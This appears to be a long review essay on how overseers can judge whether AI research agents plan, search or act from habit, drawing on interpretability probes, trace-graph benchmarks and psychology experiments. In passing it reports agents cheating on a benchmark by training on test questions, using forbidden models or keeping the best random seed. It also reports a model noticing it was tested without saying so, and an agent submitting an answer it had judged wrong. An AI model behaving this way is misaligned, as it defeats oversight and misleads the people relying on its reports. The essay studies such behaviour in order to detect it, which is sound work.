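An agent's activations may also show whether it is foraging. Psychologists study how people search their memories by asking them to name as many animals as they can. People tend to name several from one group, such as farm animals, before switching to another, much as a foraging bird moves between bushes. Leckie, Todd and Foster (September 2026) gave this task to five small open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families in *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*.

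They used a tool called the J-lens, which uses activations in the middle of the network to estimate which words a model is disposed to produce. At each point, they took the 25 strongest words and counted the animals from the current group that the model hadn't yet named. The fewer there were, the more likely the model was to switch groups. In three of the four models they could test, this count predicted switches better than the total number of unnamed animals left in the group. The models thus seemed to leave a group when they were running out of animals they could readily produce, which is consistent with the marginal value theorem.

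The researchers also looked for a general sign of switching that didn't depend on the group. They applied a probe to Gemma-2-9B's activations just before the next animal, and it scored a switch higher than a non-switch 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the corresponding direction to the activations raised the share of switches from 29% to 70%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 7%. Random directions had much less effect, but the real direction was also less effective in some of the other models.

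Steering didn't necessarily make the search better. In one published sample, the steered model stayed almost entirely with farm animals and pets, and named "cow" four times among 21 animals. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noise from some positions in the text corrupts the J-lens's estimates, and they offer an improved version of the lens. This problem doesn't affect the general switching direction, which doesn't depend on the J-lens.

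Like the bird, the model can leave at the right time without looking ahead, so this is evidence of guided search, not planning. Leckie and colleagues don't know whether the same signals occur in larger models, or when a model searches for documents or solutions.

### From short tasks to research

A research agent may have to plan much further ahead than a model solving a 64-square Sokoban level or choosing a rhyme a few words away. It may run an experiment for 40 minutes, read thousands of words of output and return to an idea the next day. It can also keep its plan in its notes and reread them before each step. Its activations will then contain the plan because it has just read it, and a probe could detect the plan whether or not the agent was going to follow it. An overseer looking for an internal plan should therefore record the activations before the agent has written anything about the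 step it may be planning.

Probes also need a list of possible actions and many examples of each. In Sokoban, every square has five possible labels, and the researchers trained their probes on 3,000 games. If each run of a research agent takes 100 experiments of five minutes, 3,000 runs would take one machine almost three years. Fewer runs might be enough, since each contains many decisions, but most research decisions don't come from a fixed list.

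Studying one decision would be more practical. The overseer could use the earlier choice between a new learning rate and a larger network, where the larger network helps only after a second change. The agent could face this choice in many short, slightly different tasks without having to run the experiments. The overseer would train a probe to detect a representation of the second change before the agent mentioned it, then suppress that representation. If the agent now preferred the learning rate, and random perturbations of the same size had no such effect, the second change had probably influenced its choice. The overseer would still learn little about how the agent plans a whole project.

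Newer tools avoid the fixed list by translating activations into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't write this down. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. A description that mentioned B's next experiment would need similar checks.

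Interpretability researchers have become less ambitious about explaining whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic a year later, with a focus on safety work that can prove useful within 18 months. Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that monitor activations directly, because models may now do more of their thinking without writing it down.

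## Hypotheses, tests and revisions in research records

Most overseers can read an agent's trace, though few can examine its network's activations. They can look in the trace for the parts of a scientific argument: a hypothesis, a test that could count against it, a result, and a revision if the result warrants one. Psychologists looked for these parts in people's work long before research agents existed, and found that good researchers don't always begin with a hypothesis.

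### Two searches in one discovery

The psychologists David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar proposed in *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning* (1988) that discovery requires searching through both possible hypotheses and possible experiments. A hypothesis helps the researcher choose which experiment to run, and the result helps them choose which hypothesis to consider next.

*Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes* (Dunbar and Klahr, 1988) describes an experiment with a toy robot tank that carries out a typed list of instructions, such as moving forward or firing its cannon. Twenty university students learned every key except one, labelled RPT, and then had to find out what it did while thinking aloud. The key takes a number N and repeats the last N instructions once. Seventeen of the students began by assuming that N was the number of repetitions.

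Many experiments can't correct this mistake. If the program has one instruction and N is 1, the tank runs it twice, which fits almost any hypothesis. An informative program has at least three different instructions and an N greater than 1 but less than the number of instructions. If the program is "forward, fire, turn" and N is 2, the tank runs the program and then repeats "fire, turn" once, which only the correct rule predicts.

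Nineteen students found the rule within 45 minutes, in one of two ways. Those whom Dunbar and Klahr call Theorists saw that their results didn't fit the idea that N counts repetitions, thought of another role for N, and tested it. The Experimenters also gave up on that idea but had no replacement. They varied N and the length of the program without stating a hypothesis until they saw the pattern in the results of an informative program.

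| Average per student | 7 Theorists | 13 Experimenters |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 9.3 | 18.4 |
| Experiments without a stated hypothesis | 0.8 | 6.1 |
| Minutes | 11.4 | 24.5 |

For a while, an Experimenter's record looks like brute-force search. But the Experimenters were looking for a new idea, and they recognised it when they saw it. Klahr (1994), in *Children, Adults, and Machines as Discovery Systems*, describes collecting data without a clear theory as an essential part of discovery. (The model has since grown. Schunn and Klahr (1995), in *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery*, add searches for ways to represent the data and for kinds of experiment.)

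Dunbar and Klahr also gave the task to 22 children aged 8 to 11. Only two found the rule, although 14 were certain that they had. The others failed because of how they handled their results, with many ignoring a result that didn't fit their rule, or changing the rule to fit the latest result and forgetting the earlier ones. Informative programs made up 17% of the total for both the children and the students, so a list of the programs alone would have been a poor guide to who was reasoning well.

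### Turning a trace into a graph

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, looked for similar patterns in language models. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the metals dissolved in a solution or work out the wiring of a hidden circuit. The models, GPT-4o (2024), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) and GPT-OSS-120B (2025), are now well out of date. Each ran in two simple scaffolds, with 20 to 40 model calls per task.

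To analyse the reasoning, the researchers turned 626 of the traces into graphs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled parts of each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments or commitments to an answer. It then linked these parts, for example a hypothesis to its test, the test to the evidence it returned, and the evidence to a judgment it informed. Other links show that evidence contradicts a hypothesis or that a new hypothesis replaces an old one. A program then searched the graphs for certain patterns. For example, evidence counts as ignored if no link leads from it to a judgment or hypothesis.

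| Found at least once in a trace | All | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the agent ignored | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| A hypothesis that it never tested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| A hypothesis that it revised after contrary evidence | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

(The opening of the paper's appendix gives much lower rates of revision, 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o, but these conflict with the appendix's own table and with the overall figure.)

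Some failures are obvious. In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule and suspected a particular compound. It simulated the compound's spectrum and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real sample showed three. It wrote that the compound was wrong, but submitted it as its final answer anyway, on the grounds that simulations can contain errors.

The overall percentages are harder to interpret because longer traces give an agent more chances to overlook something. Agents left some evidence unused in 68% of traces, which doesn't mean they ignored 68% of their evidence. If an agent overlooks 5% of its results, a trace with 10 results has a 40% chance of containing an overlooked one, and a trace with 30 results has a 79% chance. Claude, the best of the three models, had the highest rate of ignored evidence, possibly because it made the most tool calls.

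The labelling rules probably raise the rate further. Every message from a tool counted as evidence, so even a notice that a file had been saved could count as ignored evidence. This could explain why the rate was higher for fixed procedures (82%) than for hypothesis-driven tasks (60%). The labelling model also saw only 20 messages at a time and was told to leave out uncertain links. If an agent used a result 30 messages later, the graph would probably show no link. Three experts checked 25 of the graphs and agreed with 95.7% of the labels and links, but this check was poorly suited to finding missing links.

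The researchers also measured reliability as the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts. For tasks that required identifying unknown molecules or ions, this chance fell below 5% after four to six attempts. Such a fall is not itself a sign of bad reasoning, because an agent that succeeds half the time has only a 3% chance of succeeding five times in a row. But it does mean that one good result is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

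A further experiment tested whether agents can recover from a bad start. The researchers replayed part of an earlier run and let the agent continue from there. In the two identification domains, agents that took over near the end of a failed run almost never succeeded, and replaying the first steps of a successful run barely helped unless the replay stopped a step or two before the answer. An overseer could test a research agent the same way by starting it partway down a known dead end and seeing whether it turns back.

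Ríos-García and colleagues compared two simple scaffolds that differ mainly in how the model writes its tool calls. The choice of scaffold accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success, and they conclude from this that better scaffolds can't repair these failures. But when Oota and colleagues had software enforce a plan, success on household tasks rose a lot.

### Only actions can support a claim

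In October 2026, Shi and colleagues published results for much newer models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Their method, Open-Endedness Bench, also turns a trace into a graph, but it separates what the agent did from what it wrote. Actions include probes, which gather evidence before a change, and checks, which test a stated expectation. Statements include beliefs, conjectures, predictions, and assumptions that the agent relies on without testing. Each statement starts as untested, and only the result of an executed action can change its status to supported or contradicted, so an agent can't support a claim by repeating it or citing its own earlier notes.

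A language model extracts the actions and statements and must quote the trace for each one. Software discards any quotation that doesn't appear word for word in the cited step. To connect them, the model answers narrow questions, such as whether a particular check tests a particular prediction. It answers each question three times, and the majority answer is used.

In such a graph, the work of agent B, which suspected overfitting and tested dropout, would look roughly like this:

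| What B did or wrote | Type | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Read the log of the starting code | Probe | Showed training error falling while validation error rose |
| The model is overfitting | Conjecture | Based on the log |
| Dropout will raise training error and lower validation error | Prediction | Follows from the conjecture |
| Trained with dropout at 0.2 | Check | Supported the prediction and contradicted the rival idea that the model was too small |
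| Trained with dropout at 0.1 and 0.3 | Checks | Showed that neither amount was better than 0.2 |

If B's session had crashed before the first training run, the prediction would have stayed untested and earned no credit. Agent A's graph would contain 100 training runs but, if A wrote only its script, no statement for them to test. The graph would end with one belief, supported by the results, that run 71 was the best.

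The two graphs look as different as one could wish, but scoring them is another matter. Shi and colleagues score most qualities as the share of opportunities that the agent took:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{opportunities taken}}{\text{opportunities offered}}$$

Each experiment, for example, is an opportunity to read the result and draw a conclusion. B needed only three experiments and did this for all of them, but it would get no score for them. A measure with fewer than five opportunities doesn't count towards an agent's score, because the agent could do well on so few by chance.

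B would also score badly on one of Ríos-García and colleagues' measures, which counts never revising a hypothesis as a breakdown. This happened in 71% of their traces. But B had nothing to revise, because its first hypothesis survived its test. Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by looking only at ideas that the evidence contradicted and checking whether the agent repaired each one or explained why it had failed.

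### Improvements that were not real

Shi and colleagues applied their method to 119 existing runs on 12 tasks. In 91 runs, an agent had ten hours to improve a small language model by further training. In 20 others, it improved the design of a computer chip. The remaining eight were speedruns, in which it tried to beat a record for training a small language model quickly.

The logs recorded the actual results of many of the chip and speedrun experiments, so the researchers could check the agents' interpretations against them. A result counted as a real improvement if it beat the previous best in that run.

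| How the agent read the result | Real improvement: speedrun | Real improvement: chips | Later experiment built on it: speedrun | Later experiment built on it: chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 29% | 91% | 52% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Gave no reading | 3% | 31% | 33% | 51% |

On the speedrun, a result the agents called an improvement was far more likely to be one than a result they dismissed. But about five in six of the results they called improvements were not, and the agents built on nearly all the results they called improvements. Of 324 follow-up experiments, 194 (60%) built on a false improvement. On the chip tasks, an experiment the agent called an improvement was no more likely to be one than an experiment it didn't comment on.

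Noise explains much of the error on the speedrun, where running the same training code twice changed the result by more than most of the agents' edits did. The standard may also be stricter than what some agents meant, since an agent can truthfully call a result better than the previous one even if it doesn't beat the best so far.

An agent can have a clear hypothesis, test it, and plan its next five experiments around an improvement that was only luck. Its graph would look like B's. To check whether such a plan has a sound basis, an overseer could rerun the experiments that most of the later work depends on, which takes much less time than repeating the whole session.

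### Checking the method, and what went with success

The training benchmark's own auditors had already checked 90 of the runs for agents that trained on the test questions or used a forbidden model. They found cheating in 11. Without access to these findings, Shi and colleagues' method flagged 10 of the 11. It missed one because the script that prepared the training data wasn't in the record.

The method flagged 23 runs in all, so most of its flags fell on runs that the auditors had cleared or not judged. Those flags may still be correct, because the method also checks for other kinds of cheating, such as repeating a run with different random seeds and keeping the best score. The agreement is good evidence that the method can detect cheating, but it doesn't show whether the method finds hypotheses and links them to the right experiments.

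The only evidence for the reasoning scores comes from repeated scoring. The median difference between two scores for the same record was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the same model gave both, and 0.08 when a different model gave the second. Some scores were less stable. On 12 chip records, changing the judge moved the score for well-founded beliefs by 0.16 on average, about as much as changing the agent moved it on the training tasks (0.15). An overseer therefore shouldn't compare two agents on this score unless the same judge has scored both.

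The researchers also asked which features of a run correlated with a good outcome. The number of steps had almost no correlation (rank correlation 0.03). The number of ideas the agent first tested in the second half of the run had the strongest (0.53). On nine of ten tasks, the best run tested more of these late ideas than the worst run. On the chip tasks, the fourth and later attempts at an idea made up 36% of the experiments but produced only 10% of the real gain.

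This fits foraging theory, in which a searcher should leave a patch once it yields little. But the researchers picked the strongest of several relations, which tends to exaggerate the effect. When one model had done the same task twice, the better run had more late ideas in 11 of 16 pairs, and chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in ten. Success may also keep an agent working longer. On every chip task the best run stopped later than the worst, and the median run stopped after using only 19% of its time. Even if late ideas help, they could come from planning or from a habit of trying something different.

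### When the record contains no hypothesis

Shi and colleagues acknowledge two important blind spots in their method. One is that an agent that only adjusts settings may express its thinking through the numbers it chooses. If it tries dropout at 0.2, then 0.1, then 0.3, and stops, it seems to be checking both sides of a good value, but without any text the method has almost nothing to extract.

This method also misses reasoning that the record leaves out. On the training tasks, the models scored very differently on running experiments that answered questions they had written down.

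| Model | Score for experiments | Statements made before the experiment that tested them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.08 | 2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.29 | 3% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.48 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.42 | 33% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.51 | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.51 | 43% |

A model whose record omits its reasoning scores low on this measure however well it thinks, so Claude Opus 5's low score in the table doesn't show that it hardly ever knows why it is running an experiment. The researchers say their method can't distinguish unwritten reasoning from reasoning that didn't occur. How often agents stated hypotheses first also depended far more on the model (59% of the variation) than on the task (2%), which could equally reflect differences in how the models think or in how much they or their scaffolds record. As the previous section described, newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing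 it down, so the measure is likely to miss more of it.

A missing hypothesis is weak evidence that no thought went into an experiment. The students in Dunbar and Klahr's study were told to say everything they were thinking, and still ran 28% of their experiments without stating a hypothesis.

An agent's reaction to surprise can reveal expectations it never wrote down. One of the students thought that the RPT key would repeat only the last instruction. When the tank repeated the whole program instead, the student called this strange and ran the same program again. An agent that expected a particular result has a reason to repeat the run, look for a bug or change direction when it gets a different one, whereas a script working through a grid will continue. An overseer could therefore replace one result with an implausible one and watch what the agent does next. The false result should contradict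 a likely hypothesis without being impossible, because even an agent with no hypothesis might notice an accuracy of 140%.

The overseer can also require a written prediction before every run, as in the earlier test where the agent ranks its candidates in advance. However, the requirement may itself cause an agent to think ahead when it otherwise wouldn't, so the overseer should check whether the agent's choices change when the requirement is removed.

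### Giving up ideas too soon and projects too late

The tasks so far came with a score or a correct answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a July study by the research group CRUX, gave agents questions from two unpublished AI papers and asked them to write their own papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other asked for a detector that warns when the kind of data given to a tabular model has changed. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, including an extension. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

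The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing their own computing environments. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. From the logs, the researchers concluded that the problems arose after those first hypotheses.

The agent working on the detector considered and rejected six approaches within the first 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It spent the remaining time on a paper in which it argued that no such detector could exist. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Its first method gave some positive results, so it never tried the other two it had planned to compare. Both agents made small repairs when criticised, such as rerunning an experiment or narrowing a claim. Other AI systems reviewing the work kept finding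 serious weaknesses, but neither agent abandoned its approach and started again.

The detector project's tests were too small to justify its revisions, but a graph could still make the project look exemplary because it contains hypotheses, tests, and beliefs revised after contrary evidence. Suppose that one of the six ideas works and that a quick test would detect this only 30% of the time. An agent that drops every idea after one failed test will throw away the good one 70% of the time. An overseer therefore has to check whether each test was large enough to detect the effect if it existed, as well as count the revisions.

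The agents also began with their most ambitious idea and worked down, so rejecting ideas too quickly left them with the least interesting one. This resembled greedy search, since they dropped any idea that didn't work immediately. They believed bad results too easily, whereas the false improvements on the speedrun came from agents believing good results too easily. The researchers found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their data to make a paper look better.

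The CRUX study had only five runs, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have pushed the detector agent towards its negative conclusion. The researchers repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold. This agent spent its $3,000 budget for model use in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had too little left to test the one it chose properly. Its experiments were again too small and its conclusion was again negative, so the problem was not limited to one model or scaffold.

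The researchers disagree about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into an early view. An overseer could test these explanations by giving a fresh session of the same model the question and the budget remaining at hour 14, with no record of the failed approaches. The original agents could have done this themselves by starting helpers with a clean context, but they rarely used helpers to start over. If the fresh session found a promising new approach, the first agent's accumulated record was probably holding it back. If the fresh session went through the same six ideas and stopped, the model probably had no others.

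## What the difference predicts when the task changes

The agents in the CRUX study were capable engineers, and an overseer who had seen only their engineering would have expected better papers from them. How an agent succeeded might be a better guide to its next task than how often it succeeded. The argument for this has five premises:

1. Brute-force search works only if the agent can afford many trials, the evaluator is sound, and good solutions are common enough for the budget.
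2. Planning works only if the agent can predict fairly accurately what its actions will do.
3. A new task can remove any of these conditions.
4. An agent's past behaviour shows which conditions it relied on.
5. The agent will rely on the same conditions again.

If all five premises are true, an overseer can check which conditions a new task lacks and predict which agents will fail. Agent A, which swept a grid, should fail when it can do only a few runs. Agent B, which tested a suspicion about overfitting, should fail when its knowledge of networks no longer applies. The first three premises need only small corrections, but the last two are much less secure.

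### What each way of working needs

| Change in the task | Effect on brute-force search | Effect on planning |
|---|---|---|
| A run takes a week instead of five minutes | Too few trials | Small, if the first predictions are good |
| Nobody can score the result | No way to pick a winner | The agent can still choose, but can't check its choice |
| One change in a million works, not one in fifty | Almost certain failure with 100 runs | Small, if the agent can predict which change works |
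| The system behaves in unfamiliar ways | None | Predictions fail |

A faulty evaluator also does more damage to brute-force search than to planning. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 is good, and that the evaluator passes every good candidate but also one bad candidate in 100. Out of 10,000 blind tries, about 10 good candidates and 100 bad ones will pass, so only about 9% of the candidates that pass will be good. If a planner's predictions are accurate enough that half of its proposals are good, about 99% of the proposals that pass the same evaluator will be good.

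A planner's predictions can be inexact as long as they put a good option near the top of the list. A planner that tests its predictions can also find out if they are wrong. B's first run, for example, could have contradicted its forecast. But a planner that trusts a bad model can do worse than random search, because it may never try the options its model rules out.

In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that can use ever more computation, above all search and learning, eventually beat methods that rely on people's knowledge of a problem. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. On this view, if a new task removes a condition that brute-force search needs, more computation may soon restore it. If one change in a million works and each test takes five minutes, a million tests would take one machine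 nine and a half years, but a thousand machines could finish them in three and a half days.

Sutton argues against relying on knowledge that people build in by hand. His argument doesn't rule out planning, since chess and Go programs search in a model before they move. More computation can't shorten a year-long medical trial or repair a faulty evaluator.

### Greedy search on 18 research tasks

FML-bench (May 2026) gives some evidence on whether search suffers when improvements are rare. Zou and colleagues ran six agents three times on each of 18 tasks, for a total of 324 runs. Every agent used the same model, GPT-5.4, and the same code editor, so the differences in results came from the scaffolds' search procedures.

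The simplest agent nearly tied with the most elaborate. Autoresearch, the greedy agent, averaged 0.192, and The AI Scientist v2, which keeps a tree of earlier versions and extends the most promising one, averaged 0.193. AIRA, which uses Monte Carlo tree search, tied for last place at 0.132.

Zou and colleagues then divided the tasks into nine with "dense" opportunities for improvement and nine with "sparse" ones. They also built a seventh agent, AdaptiveSearch, which starts greedily and branches out from several earlier versions once progress stalls.

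| Agent | All tasks | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveSearch | 0.208 | 0.345 | 0.071 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 0.193 | about 0.32 | 0.067 |
| Autoresearch | 0.192 | 0.349 | 0.035 |

Autoresearch came first of the seven agents on the dense tasks and sixth on the sparse ones. This is what one would expect if greedy search needs frequent improvements, but the researchers made the split after the runs, using the agents' own results. For each run they calculated

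$$\phi = \frac{\sum_{k \in P} \text{imp}_k}{\sum_{k \in P} d_k/d_{\max}}$$

where $P$ is the set of steps that beat the starting code, $\text{imp}_k$ is the improvement at step $k$, and $d_k/d_{\max}$ is the code's distance from the starting code as a share of the farthest distance in the run.

This formula depends on how large improvements are, not on how common they are. An agent that beats the starting code once in 100 steps, by 0.3, gets ten times the density of one that beats it 90 times, by 0.03 each time, at the same distance. The "dense" tasks are therefore those where successful changes brought large gains. On the sparse tasks, Autoresearch first beat the starting code at step 10.7 on average, not much later than the 9.2 average over all tasks.

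Judging by the scores for individual tasks, two image-recognition tasks also account for nearly all of The AI Scientist v2's lead over Autoresearch in the sparse group. Its three runs on one of them varied widely, with an average of 0.245 and a standard deviation of 0.182. AdaptiveSearch is weak confirmation too, because the researchers designed it after seeing the pattern and tested it on the same 18 tasks.

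The benchmark used twelve measures of how a run went to look for what predicts success, and four had a statistically significant correlation with the final score. Testing twelve measures makes chance findings more likely, so the Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by twelve, which lowers it to about 0.004. How far the code moved from its starting point ($p = 0.039$) and how narrowly the search kept to a few directions ($p = 0.011$) are then no longer significant. A third measure, the average of the best score so far over the whole run, partly overlaps with the final score by definition.

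The remaining signal is early improvement. Across all tasks, runs that beat the starting code sooner tended to finish higher (rank correlation −0.29), but the sparse tasks showed almost no such relation (0.02). On those tasks, runs that made more of their gains in the second half tended to do better (0.24). Trusting fast starters because of the overall correlation would therefore have misled an overseer on the sparse tasks, which make up half the set.

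The number of distinct kinds of solution an agent tried was unrelated to its score. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) cites an earlier finding that diverse ideas do predict success on MLE-bench, a set of 75 data-science competitions. The two results may not conflict, since different ideas can lead to similar code. Neither result distinguishes planning from brute force, because the same greedy scaffold could run a model that predicts each change's effect or one that guesses.

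### Tests that separate planning from habit

An agent's past behaviour can be hard to interpret because the agent may have been acting from habit rather than searching or planning. Acting from habit means repeating what worked before in similar circumstances without predicting the result this time. On familiar tasks, habit and planning usually lead to the same action. Psychologists have developed tests for animals and people that change the task so that habit and planning lead to different actions.

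A detour test blocks an animal's usual route to a goal and leaves open another that the animal knows but has never had a reason to take. An animal that knows how the places connect can switch to the open route at once, while one that has only learned which way to turn must start again by trial and error. The Sokoban experiment described earlier resembled a detour test. The researchers closed the short route inside the network's representation, and the network usually found the long one.

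An outcome devaluation test changes the value of the goal but not the routes to it. A rat learns to press one lever for one flavour of food and a second lever for another. The experimenter then feeds it one of the flavours away from the levers, makes it ill, and returns it to the levers. A rat that predicts which food each lever will bring should avoid the lever for the food that made it ill, while a rat that presses from habit should treat the levers alike, because both have rewarded it equally well. Neither lever delivers food during the test, since otherwise the rat could learn the new values by trying the levers.

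A devaluation test produces few informative choices, but the task that Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed for *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* produces dozens from each person. Each of 17 people made about 200 pairs of choices. The first choice in each pair was between two symbols, called A1 and B1 here. A1 led to a green screen 70% of the time and to a blue screen 30% of the time, and B1 did the reverse. Each screen then offered two options, whose chances of paying money changed slowly during the experiment.

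The revealing trials are those on which something unusual happens. Suppose a player values both screens at 0.5, chooses A1, lands on the blue screen against the odds, and wins. The player now raises the value of the blue screen to 0.6. A planner works out the value of each symbol from where it usually leads:

$$Q(\text{A1}) = 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.53, \qquad Q(\text{B1}) = 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.57$$

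The planner should switch from A1 to B1 because B1 is the better way to reach the blue screen. A player who acts from habit should choose A1 again because that choice was followed by a win.

People used both habit and planning. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as habit predicts, but the effect was smaller after an unusual transition, as planning predicts. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, the median weight was 61% for habit and 39% for planning, though the weights varied a good deal from person to person.

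### How simple rules imitate planning

Passing such a test doesn't prove that someone planned. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) simulated several kinds of player on the two-step task and on a simpler version with larger differences between good and bad options.

One simulated player uses the last trial as a cue. It learns a separate habit for each combination of screen and result, such as "after a win on the blue screen, choose B1". It never represents that B1 usually leads to the blue screen, yet it switches after an unusual win just as a planner does. Another player infers which screen is currently better and makes a fixed choice for each. Both players look like planners even in a statistical analysis that corrects for other confounds.

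Players have a reason to learn these rules in the simpler version of the task, because following them earns more than ordinary habit does. In the original task there is little reason to plan, because the simulated planner won on 55.7% of trials and the habitual player on 55.8%. A research agent could look like a poor planner on a task where planning brings no advantage.

If agent B was only repeating a memorised remedy, it was following the same kind of rule, one that links a cue to an action without predicting anything about the network. B's written forecast is evidence that it had more than such a rule, but the forecast also appears in textbooks, so B could have memorised that too.

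The imitations depend on a fixed relation between cue and action, so the remedy is to change it. In *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues (2021) did this with mice by occasionally reversing where the two first choices usually led. A rule such as "after a reward on the left, choose the top port" would then be right in one period and wrong in the next. The 17 mice still learned to choose the better option, and did so 68% of the time by the end of a period in which one option was better. Their behaviour was best fitted by a mixture of planning and habit, with some forgetting and a tendency to repeat earlier choices.

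### A test for agents A and B

An overseer could combine these ideas in a series of short jobs. In each job the agent receives the training log of a small language model and a tool with two settings. According to the tool's manual, K1 turns on dropout and K2 enlarges the network. Some logs show overfitting, which calls for K1, and others show a network that is too small, which calls for K2. The agent gets a score after each practice job, so it can learn to use K1 whenever the validation error rises.

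The overseer then changes something, gives the agent another log that shows overfitting, and lets it choose once without returning a score. The agent could face four kinds of change:

| What the overseer changes | B, if it plans | B, if it has learned "rising validation error means K1" |
|---|---|---|
| The manual swaps the meanings of K1 and K2 | K2 | K1 |
| The user now wants the model to memorise its training text exactly | K2 | K1 |
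| K1 no longer works, but the agent can add training text or raise the learning rate | Adds text | No clear preference |
| The manual has a new layout | K1 | K1 |

The first row reverses the connection between action and result, as in the mouse experiment. The second is a devaluation test, in which dropout has the same effect as before but the user no longer wants the result. The third is a detour. The last is a control to catch an agent that has learned to do the opposite whenever the manual changes.

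Agent A would have to guess in this test, because its script chooses settings by comparing scores and the test provides none. If the overseer allowed enough runs and returned scores that reflected the user's new wish, A would find the right setting after every change. The test changes the task to tell planning from habit, and withholds scores to tell both from brute-force search.

Twenty jobs with swapped settings would be enough for a first answer. An agent that chose at random would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, and one that acted from habit would get nearly all wrong. The detour is weaker evidence than the first two changes, because textbooks also recommend more training text for overfitting. Even a perfect result would show only that B can predict one step ahead when it knows the mechanism. To find out whether B can plan with an unfamiliar mechanism, the overseer would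 have to invent one, describe it in the manual, and see whether B can work out its consequences.

### Whether an agent will work the same way again

Even if the overseer has established that B planned, B may not plan next time. In research reviewed by Akam, Costa and Dayan, rats that respond to devaluation early in training often stop responding to it after long practice, so the same animal can plan a task at first and later do it from habit. In the mouse experiment, the mice behaved radically differently when the first choices always led to the same places, and the researchers inferred that they had used a different strategy. If research agents are similar, even small changes to a task could change how they work.

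AdaptiveSearch's record could mislead an overseer. It never leaves its greedy phase on a task where greedy search keeps succeeding, so an overseer who had watched it only on such tasks would expect it to get stuck on a harder one, when it would actually start to branch out. A language model can make a similar switch without any rule in its scaffold, for instance by sweeping a grid when runs take five minutes and thinking carefully when they take a week. The developer may also replace the model or the scaffold between tasks.

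An agent's way of choosing a strategy may be stable even if its strategy isn't, which is a weaker and more plausible form of the fifth premise. To learn how the agent chooses, the overseer has to observe it under several conditions. Running B with budgets of three, ten and 100 runs, with and without a reliable score, would show when it starts to rely on trial and error. The overseer could then base a prediction on the condition most like the new task, though the prediction is less useful if nothing in the agent's record resembles that task.

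Some evidence suggests that research agents do worse on unfamiliar subjects. Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, a working paper from the Geneva Graduate Institute, used a tournament in which a language model compares economics papers two at a time. The analysis covered 928 papers by AI agents and 41 by people. Zampa measured how familiar each paper's subject was by comparing its abstract with 1.67 million others and calculating how closely the nearest 100 resembled it.

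AI-written papers on more familiar subjects did better. An increase of one standard deviation in familiarity was associated with 45 more Elo points (95% confidence interval 7 to 83), enough to raise an even chance of winning to about 56%. For human-written papers, the increase was associated with 11 more points (interval −34 to 56).

The contrast between the two groups is uncertain, because the interval for people includes the figure for AI. A direct test of the difference in Elo points was also inconclusive, although a second, more cautious rating did show a difference. The human papers came from leading journals, which had already filtered out weak work on unusual subjects. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, may rate papers on familiar subjects higher. Zampa takes the small contrast with human papers as evidence that this bias isn't the whole explanation, but calls the result suggestive.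 The study didn't look at how the agents worked, so it can't show whether planners handled unfamiliar subjects better than searchers did.

Agents that choose their own problems may rarely reach unfamiliar subjects. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, had five agent frameworks and five models propose 219,655 research ideas, each starting from five related papers. The prompts called for novelty, in one case for ideas "unlike anything seen before". The ideas still stayed closer to the starting papers (average distance 0.322) than later human papers citing those starting papers did (0.410).

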